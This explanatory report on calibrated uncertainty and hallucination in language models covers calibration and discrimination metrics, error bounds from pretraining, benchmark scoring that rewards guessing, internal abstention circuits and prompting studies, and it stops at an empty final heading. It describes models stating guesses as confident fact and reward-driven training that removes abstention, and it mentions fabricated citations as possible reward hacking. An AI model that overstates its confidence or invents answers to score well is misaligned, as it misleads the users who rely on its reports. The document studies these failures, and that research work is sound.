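# Calibrated uncertainty in language models and the role of retrieval grounding

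## What does it mean for a language model to express uncertainty honestly?

Large language models are programs that generate text, including the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people use these chatbots to look up facts, and some of the replies are wrong. A model's uncertainty is calibrated when the confidence it expresses in an answer matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. In retrieval grounding, the system around the model fetches documents and ties the claims in an answer to them. Both are meant to let readers tell reliable answers from guesses.

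Take an obscure question: which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*? Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, offer it as an example of the rare facts on which models without a search tool still go wrong. Suppose that a model did not retain the answer from its training, and that the name it happens to produce is KING-TV, a Seattle station. It could reply in any of these ways:

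- "It debuted on KING-TV in Seattle."
- "It may have been KING-TV in Seattle, but I'm not sure."
- "I don't know."

If the guess is wrong, the flat statement misleads. The hedged reply contains the same wrong name but warns the reader to check it. The last reply is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer. It misleads nobody, but it also withholds the guess when the guess would have been right.

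Here, "hallucination" means a plausible false statement made without any sign of doubt. A wrong guess is therefore a hallucination if the model states it flatly, but not if the model hedges it. Many researchers use the word for any factual error. Yona and colleagues argue for the narrower sense, and much of their case depends on that definition.

### Why fluent text carries no mark of its reliability

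A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The program picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this loop looks up facts. After "It debuted on", the name of some station has to follow. The reader doesn't see the probabilities, and the sentence is equally grammatical whether the model put 95% of the probability on one name or spread it thinly over a dozen.

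In a March 2025 test, the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for each article's headline, date and publisher. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time, used a hedge such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Those products are long out of date, so the figures illustrate the problem but not its current size. The next section explains why models guess in this way.

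### Stated confidence, internal confidence and the match between them

Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in a reply, either as a number ("80%") or in words ("probably"). Words are more natural but less precise. In the experiments on human readers and speakers that Ulmer and colleagues review, "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on context. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Numbers don't fully solve the problem, because speakers round them and a figure like "65%" can suggest unjustified precision.

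Internal confidence is how sure the model is by its own computation. One can estimate it from the token probabilities, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Yona and colleagues use repeated answers. For an answer A and k further samples, they define

confidence(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / k

A language model assigns separate raw probabilities to "1961" and "August 4, 1961", even though the two answers agree on the year. Counting contradictions between sampled answers avoids this problem. If the model answers KING-TV and six of ten further samples name a different station, its internal confidence in KING-TV is 0.4.

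Faithful uncertainty is agreement between stated and internal confidence on each single answer, whether or not the answer is true. To measure it, Yona and colleagues first need a number for the wording. They call this number decisiveness: the probability that a reader would give to the claim on the strength of the wording alone. In practice a second language model plays the reader. The score for a reply is then

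faithfulness = 1 − average over its claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose the judge rates the flat KING-TV sentence at 0.95 and the hedged one at 0.45. If the model's internal confidence is 0.4, the flat reply scores 0.45 and the hedged reply scores 0.95. "I don't know" makes no claim, so the formula does not apply to it.

A model whose samples nearly always agree could state every answer without hedging and still get a high raw score for faithfulness. The adjusted score therefore averages evenly across levels of internal confidence, so that rare low-confidence answers count as much as common high-confidence ones. An adjusted score of 0.5 means that the wording has no relation to internal confidence. The paper reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current state-of-the-art models, which is not much better.

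Faithfulness is a modest standard because it doesn't require the answer to be correct. If all ten samples name KING-TV and KING-TV is wrong, stating it without a hedge is faithful but false. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them. They consider the modest standard an advantage because the output only has to match the model's internal state, which is available in principle, while the facts about the world may not be. They also warn that a model could learn to hedge from surface cues, such as a question mentioning something rare, regardless of its internal confidence. Distinguishing this imitation from faithful hedging takes experiments that change the internal state and check whether the wording changes too.

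A single number also leaves out the reason for doubt. "It depends on which series you mean" and "I do not recall" may reflect the same probability, but the reader needs to respond to them differently.

### Calibration and discrimination, with twenty answers

Calibration compares confidence with the facts. A model is calibrated if, of the many answers it gives at 80%, about 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

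ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, use ten bins, as is common, and repeat a rule of thumb from earlier work that an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory.

Suppose a model gives twenty answers. It attaches 90% to ten of them, of which seven are right, and 60% to the other ten, of which five are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The model is overconfident in both bins. (With ten answers to a bin, gaps of this size could be luck. Real tests need far more.)

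The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 and one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36, so confident errors raise the score most. The score for the twenty answers is 0.255.

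A reader most wants a way to tell the good answers from the bad ones, and neither number isolates how well confidence separates them. This property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. In the example, the 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones form 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 pairs and ties in 46, so AUROC is (35 + 23) / 96, or about 0.60.

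Now keep the same twenty answers and change only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten answers (7 right), 60% on ten (5 right) | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 60% on all twenty (12 right) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 70% on ten answers (7 right), 50% on ten (5 right) | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |

A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the reader tell which answers are more likely to be right. Yona and colleagues use the same case to argue that calibration alone is the wrong target. The Brier score only partly guards against this problem. Here the uninformative model scores better than the original one, because the original's overconfidence hurts its score more than its slight ability to separate right answers from wrong ones helps.

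The last row shows that relabelling a model's confidence scores can fix their calibration but can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows the model's track record can replace "90%" with "70%" and "60%" with "50%", which removes the calibration error. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the scores order the answers, and relabelling doesn't change that order.

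### The price of abstaining

Discrimination matters most when a system has to decide whether to answer. The system sets a threshold for the probability of being right and abstains when an answer falls below it. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the first row of the table answers ten of the twenty questions. Coverage falls to 50% and accuracy on the answered questions rises from 60% to 70%, but the model loses five of its twelve right answers. The model that always gives 60% answers either every question or none, whatever the threshold.

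Yona and colleagues estimate on a larger scale how many right answers are lost through abstention. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, the simulated system had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. By their reading of the literature, published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. That range relies on tests of models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and the exact losses depend on the shape of the simulated scores, so the percentages are best taken as an illustration. Still, it seems hard to dispute that a system that is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones must discard more right answers to reach the same error rate.

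Yona and colleagues' main argument for hedging is that it keeps correct answers that abstaining would discard. If a model has 60% internal confidence in each of a group of answers, and 60% are in fact right, abstaining on the whole group avoids the errors but loses the larger number of correct answers. Hedging keeps the correct answers, though it marks them all as doubtful. One objection is that people find constant hedging tiresome and may take it for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be local, attached to one date or one line of code. This answers part of the objection, but a local hedge still doesn't help a reader who needs a decision and is told only "possibly".

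In the rest of this report, a model expresses uncertainty honestly if its stated confidence matches its internal confidence on each answer and matches its accuracy over many answers. Discrimination, or how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, then determines how useful these honest statements are.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a long statement of their intended character and conduct. Its honesty norms include being "calibrated": Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This is close to faithful uncertainty. Under the same norm, Claude's uncertainty should also follow evidence and sound reasoning, even against the position of official bodies, which is closer to calibration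 proper. Because Claude should not convey less confidence than it has, blanket hedging is a fault. Elsewhere, the constitution condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version listed expressing uncertainty among several ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy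 and practice, although expressing uncertainty appears more prominent in the new version.

Both companies admit that their models may not behave as these documents describe. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the updated Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese-language report that draws on Reuters.

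### Four places to look for honesty

Everything so far concerns parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can produce from its trained weights alone. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a retriever, which searches a collection of documents and selects a few passages relevant to the question. The model then writes its answer with those passages in its input. This makes grounding possible, which means basing a claim on an identified source that supports it.

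This leaves four places where a developer can try to make uncertainty honest.

- The prompt, which is the text the model receives along with the question. An instruction there might read "give a probability with each answer" or "say so if you are not sure". It costs almost nothing and leaves the weights as they were.
- Training, which changes the weights. Developers can show the model examples of well-placed doubt, or reward it for confidence that fits the outcome.
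- A check outside the model. A separate program might put the television question ten times, compare the stations named, and block the answer if they disagree too often.
- Retrieval. The system searches for a page about the series and lets the model name a station only if the page supports it.

People who call honesty a matter of "architecture" usually mean the last two items, the system around the model, rather than the design of the neural network. "System-level" means the same here. Yona and colleagues use "harness" for the software that processes inputs, routes requests to tools such as search engines, and returns the results.

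Yona and colleagues argue that a model's own confidence still matters when its harness can look everything up. Search relieves the model of storing every fact, but the system must still decide when to search and what to do when a retrieved page contradicts the model's unaided answer. Without a usable confidence signal from the model, the harness has to fall back on crude rules, such as deciding by the type of question. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents, models that run their own searches, used their tools far more than they needed to. Excess searching wastes money and time but does not by itself make answers false, so this evidence supports only the claim about when to search. The claim about conflicts between a page and the model's memory depends on how models behave when a source is wrong.

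## Why do language models answer confidently when they do not know?

Developers train a chatbot's language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust this base model to follow instructions and answer questions, often by rewarding replies that people or automatic graders prefer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that pretraining leads models to make false statements and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards them for guessing. Yona and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that models cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

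### Why pretraining produces errors

Every plausible text that a model could write on a subject belongs to either the set of valid texts (V) or the set of errors (E). The training data contain only valid texts. The model assigns each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it assigns to errors. Any false text counts as an error, whatever its tone, so these theorems cover more than hallucinations as defined earlier.

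Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

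where δ measures a kind of miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. If a model misjudges 10% of the texts, it should write errors at least about 20% of the time. In this sense, generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

The proof treats two kinds of misjudgment separately. In the first, the model gives an error a probability above the cut-off, so the judge wrongly accepts it. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. In the second, the model gives many valid texts too little probability, so the judge rejects them. A calibrated model still gives low-probability texts as a group about the right total probability. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest has to go to errors.

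For example, when a birthday is unknown, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model names a date, its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

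### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, so the bound for them is low. Birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once in the data. With N training examples, and with |E| now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, they show that with at least 99% probability

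error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, correcting for the number of examples (N) and the number of possible wrong answers (|E|) lowers this minimum to about 18%, before subtracting the model's calibration error (δ).

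The proof holds even if the model remembers every fact it saw only once. It uses an estimate due to Alan Turing that the share of a sample occurring exactly once, called the singleton rate, approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others never appear, and the errors come from those. In their supplementary proofs, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorises every fact in its data. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model is perfectly calibrated and its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be improved much.

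The bound depends on the strong assumptions that the training data contain no errors and that questions in use follow the same distribution as in training. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it. The bound is useful only when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where real data contain falsehoods or several ways to state a fact.

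The singleton bound is uninformative for facts that recur often, such as country capitals. It also does little to explain why models have often invented citations, since published works usually appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest the cause is a poor internal representation, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### What "calibrated" means here

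The model gives some texts a probability above the cut-off. δ is the difference between how often the training distribution produces one of these texts and how often the model does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the two frequencies differed, scaling the model's probabilities for these texts up or down would lower the training loss.

So the theorems concern the probabilities of texts, not the confidence those texts express. The model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has a δ of zero, and it could still output whichever date it draws as plain fact.

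A model can avoid the minimum error rate set by the bound by abstaining. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large because the training texts mostly give answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues accept that, after post-training, a well-behaved model should therefore be poorly calibrated in this technical sense.

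Token probabilities and stated confidence can also predict different things in experiments. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a test by Kumaran in which models answered a question, reported their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness.

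Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton relation on models small enough to control. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then deliberately miscalibrated a small fine-tuned model by repeating 5% of its training examples, and its false statements fell by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, the best reduction was 8% to 10%. The results support the theory, but in models far smaller than commercial systems. Two of the *Nature* paper's authors also reviewed this study.

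### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on the facts it never learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this. Consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is positive exactly when p > L/(1 + L), which is the threshold for answering. The last column below applies the formula to a random guess at a birthday.

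| Penalty L for an error | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score of a random birthday guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | +0.003 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −8.97 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even its grading instructions could place "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

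Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini, released later that year, got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on most questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but GPT-5-mini would rank higher if scoring gave one point per correct answer and deducted more than about 0.08 points per error.

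The argument also depends on developers choosing data, methods and models with accuracy in mind, because a benchmark score doesn't change a model by itself. That seems very plausible, and three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, but the paper does not measure how strongly benchmark scores influence these choices.

Reinforcement finetuning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for correct final answers, provides more direct evidence. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that, across four open models, it could cut refusals on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. After training on ordinary maths problems, one 7-billion-parameter model declined only 2% of the unanswerable problems in a test set. It declined 90% when unanswerable problems made up a tenth of the training set and "I don't know" earned a reward.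 *KARL* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding only correctness improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

It is harder to show that rewards cause the errors of ordinary released models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) set predictions in advance and put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, from base models to fully post-trained ones. The questions were split equally among requests for well-known works, obscure but real works, and works that do not exist. If a model invents citations only because it can't recall real ones, it should do so about equally for obscure and nonexistent works. If training rewards invention, Naboulsi predicted, it should increase invention most where the incentive to invent is strongest.

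Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%, but not in the predicted pattern. Explicitly asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in the original base models. Naboulsi concludes that reward may be the cause but that this is unproven, because simply following the request for citations could produce the same results.

The scoring argument also explains why models fail to abstain better than it explains why they fail to hedge. A grader that checks only the name of the television station would give "possibly KING-TV" the same mark as "KING-TV", so accuracy scoring would neither reward nor penalize hedging.

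### The discrimination gap

Better incentives help only if the model can identify which answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues conjecture that this ability is limited, a shortfall they call a discrimination gap. They think most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts, and little from better detection of which facts are missing.

In their simulation, the system with an AUROC of 0.71 went from 75 right and 25 wrong answers per 100 questions to 36 right and 5 wrong, and declined the other 59. Under the scoring formula, answering everything scores 75 − 25L and the cautious policy scores 36 − 5L, so the cautious policy scores higher only if L, the penalty for each error, is above about 2. With an AUROC of 0.85, about 54 right answers would remain, and the break-even penalty would fall to about 1. A benchmark that took off a full point for every error would therefore still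 favour answering everything over this much caution.

Yona and colleagues cite three findings as evidence for the gap. The first is that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, often fail on one set of questions even when they detect truth on another. The second comes from an experiment that trained models to confess deliberate rule violations, which did not carry over to hallucinations. The third, that longer reasoning often increases hallucination and reduces abstention, is weaker evidence because reasoning models are commonly rewarded in training for correct final answers, and that incentive could explain the finding equally well.

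Better probes may yet find a signal that current ones miss. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a test of logical validity. It scored 50%, because the right answer to half of them was "no". A probe of its activations on the same questions reached an AUROC of 0.964. Yona and colleagues welcome the search for such signals but doubt that a single internal representation of truth covers the whole range of rare facts.

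The logic test's questions contained everything needed to work out the answer, so its result may not hold for facts that a model has to recall, such as a birthday it never learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that, in factual recall, internal signals mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. Detectors can therefore catch an answer with no knowledge behind it, but they do badly when a wrong answer comes from real associations. For example, a model asked where a politician studied may name the city where the politician made a career. For such errors in LLaMA models, AUROC was between about 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

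### What happens inside the model

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a question. They studied features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model answered "basketball". For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, those features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

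The model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for, so this mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had partly activated the familiarity features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. These are case studies of one model that is now old, and not every intervention worked. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

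Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a reply begins, the model has a score for every possible first token. They took the highest score among tokens that would start an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would start an abstention. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Some of the test questions were unanswerable, for instance because a passage lacked the necessary information.

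This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, yet it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. To locate the cause, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They pushed all the gates towards open, then towards closed, and noted which ones the decision task kept from moving. A median of 5.2% of the components mattered. Components that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the accumulated push towards answering.

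Amplifying the abstention components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used each component separately avoided much of this trade-off. On held-out questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the model's own margin, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7%. The models evidently contained information that did not affect their decisions, so Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as "a control failure rather than a knowledge failure". However, their experiments cover hallucination only on unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. Their AUROC figures therefore can't be compared with those Yona and colleagues report for separating right answers from wrong ones.

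In the Anthropic finding, abstention is the default, whereas in the circuit the push to answer comes first. Both accounts may be accurate despite the apparent contradiction, since the models and methods differ. Either mechanism can produce an answer even when the model lacks the fact that would justify it.

### Where the explanations agree and where they compete

Yona and colleagues cite earlier theorems by Kalai and Vempala to support their position. Neither group thinks hallucinations are unavoidable if a model is allowed to abstain, but both think developers are reluctant to accept the accuracy lost by abstaining.

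Researchers differ over how much changing the way models are scored would achieve. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to training objectives and evaluation incentives rather than to an inherent deficiency of language models. But if models are as poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones as Yona and colleagues suspect, new incentives would mainly make them give up right answers to avoid wrong ones. GPT-5-mini offers a rough test. When prompted always to guess, it got 21.8% of SimpleQA questions right and 76.7% wrong. Its usual abstentions removed nearly three quarters of those errors, but also about a quarter of the right answers. That is a better tradeoff than in the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, though the loss of right answers is still considerable.

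These explanations probably apply to different errors. When a fact never appeared in training, no probe can recover it, but the model may still have an internal signal that the subject is unfamiliar. Incentives and the internal balance between answering and abstaining then determine whether the model uses that signal, and better training or a better prompt could plausibly help. When a wrong answer comes from associations the model did learn, its internal states can resemble those of ordinary recall, so a stricter scoring rule would also suppress many right answers. None of these studies measures what share of current chatbots' errors is of each kind, and the value of better incentives depends heavily on that share.

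## How far can a prompt make a model admit uncertainty?

Someone who asks a model which station first showed *To Serve and Protect* can also ask it to be honest about its uncertainty. They can request a number ("Give the probability that your answer is right") or words such as "possibly" ("Hedge if you are unsure"). They can also tell the model to abstain below a threshold ("Answer only if you are more than 75% sure"), which requires it to estimate its chance of being right, compare that with 75% and act on the result. At best, such requests make the model use a confidence signal that it already has.

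### Asking for a number

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared numerical confidence with hedged wording in models' answers to short factual questions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They asked each question plainly, asked it again with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and also asked for a numerical confidence. They trained a small model on human ratings of hedged sentences to convert the hedges into numbers. The results below are for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, described earlier, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works.

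| Prompt | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Told to hedge when unsure | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Asked for a number | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

For AUROC, an abstention counts as zero confidence. That probably explains the AUROC of 0.76 for the plain question on SimpleQA, where GPT-5-mini often abstains. On PopQA, numerical confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than hedging does, but it is worse calibrated. The open model gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern on PopQA.

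Poorly calibrated models often overstate their confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked small open models how likely their answers were to be correct. The released version of OLMo 3 7B gave a figure of 90% or more for 93% of its answers, and Tulu 3 8B did so for 99%. When forced to answer every question, the twelve models in Moon's main test were right on only 35% to 61%. The bunched figures still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. When Moon averaged over all the numbers a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, AUROC was 0.79 for OLMo 3 and 0.71 for Tulu 3. Relabelling can repair calibration but not discrimination, so an inflated number can still be useful to someone who has the model's track record, though it misleads a reader who takes it at face value.

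### Asking for hedges

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of hedging on request. Sixteen models answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics, first without any instruction to express uncertainty and then with four short ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the models' internal confidence from 20 further replies to each question. It also rated how decisive each claim sounded, and its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.67. The outcome measure was the adjusted faithfulness score, which gives equal weight to each level of internal confidence.

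Without an instruction to admit uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many replies contained no hedge, even when the sampled answers disagreed widely. Picking the best prompt for each model and dataset after seeing the results raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. No single wording was consistently best.

Liu and colleagues then tried twelve more elaborate strategies on five models, including worked examples, step-by-step instructions, personas and promised rewards. The best of these raised a model's score by about 0.08 over a simple instruction, and none helped in every setting. One published prompt, designed to bring confidence into line with accuracy, has the model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before confidence is extracted. It cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

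MetaFaith also proposes a method of the same name, which borrows from research on metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. A strong language model writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The most effective version tells the model being tested that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. Compared with a simple instruction, these prompts raised a model's average score across datasets by up to 0.24, with little change in accuracy. The next table separates the effects of these two elements on PopQA, using prompts written by GPT-4o.

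| Model | Simple instruction | Examples of hedges only | Self-awareness description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The metacognitive description and the examples of hedges each produced much of the gain on their own. The examples alone achieved between about half and four fifths of it, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the description is crucial.

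A model can also score well without hedging the right claims. Suppose its internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it states everything flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, the average distance between confidence and decisiveness is 0.5, and it scores 0.5. If it attaches the same middling hedge to every claim, with a decisiveness of 0.5, the average distance is only 0.25 and it scores 0.75, as high as any result in the table. Yet readers couldn't tell from its hedges which claims are doubtful. Some of MetaFaith's gain could therefore come from more hedging overall. Human annotators chose MetaFaith replies over those produced with the simple instruction 83% of the time, which is good evidence that people prefer them but weaker evidence that the hedges fall on the right claims.

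### What "I think" stands for

Liu and Cohan (2026) later studied the uncertainty phrases themselves in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, testing 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They set a lower standard than MetaFaith by allowing a model to use a word like "perhaps" differently from people, so long as it did so consistently. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences containing it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with internal confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value for that model and dataset is 0.8.

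Within a dataset, these values were fairly stable and predicted the internal confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The values for different phrases were also close together. Their standard deviation within a dataset was only 8% to 29% of their mean, although the confidence of individual answers usually covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

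Most models' rankings of the phrases looked similar across datasets largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether such a model hedges than from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

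The metacognitive prompt made the phrases even harder to tell apart in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on. The spread of the phrases' values shrank, for example from 29% to 13% of the mean in Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the suspicion that such prompts work partly by making hedges more uniform. The values also tended to rise and fall with a model's accuracy on the dataset, so the models may be responding to how hard a type of question is. They would then be relying on the kind of surface cue that Yona and colleagues warn about.

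Even if a model used its hedging phrases consistently, what they conveyed would depend on how people read them. Tao and colleagues collected five ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. For each intended level of confidence, they accepted ratings within one standard deviation of the mean given by careful annotators. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings met this standard. Carelessness explains some of the scatter, since a few annotators gave 100 to outright refusals, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

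Language models are imperfect judges of hedges too. When asked directly, GPT-5 had a root-mean-square error of about 14 points against the average human rating, compared with about 7 for the small model trained on human ratings. MetaFaith used a different judge and prompt, so these figures don't apply directly to it, but its decisiveness scores are probably also approximate.

### Stating the scoring rule

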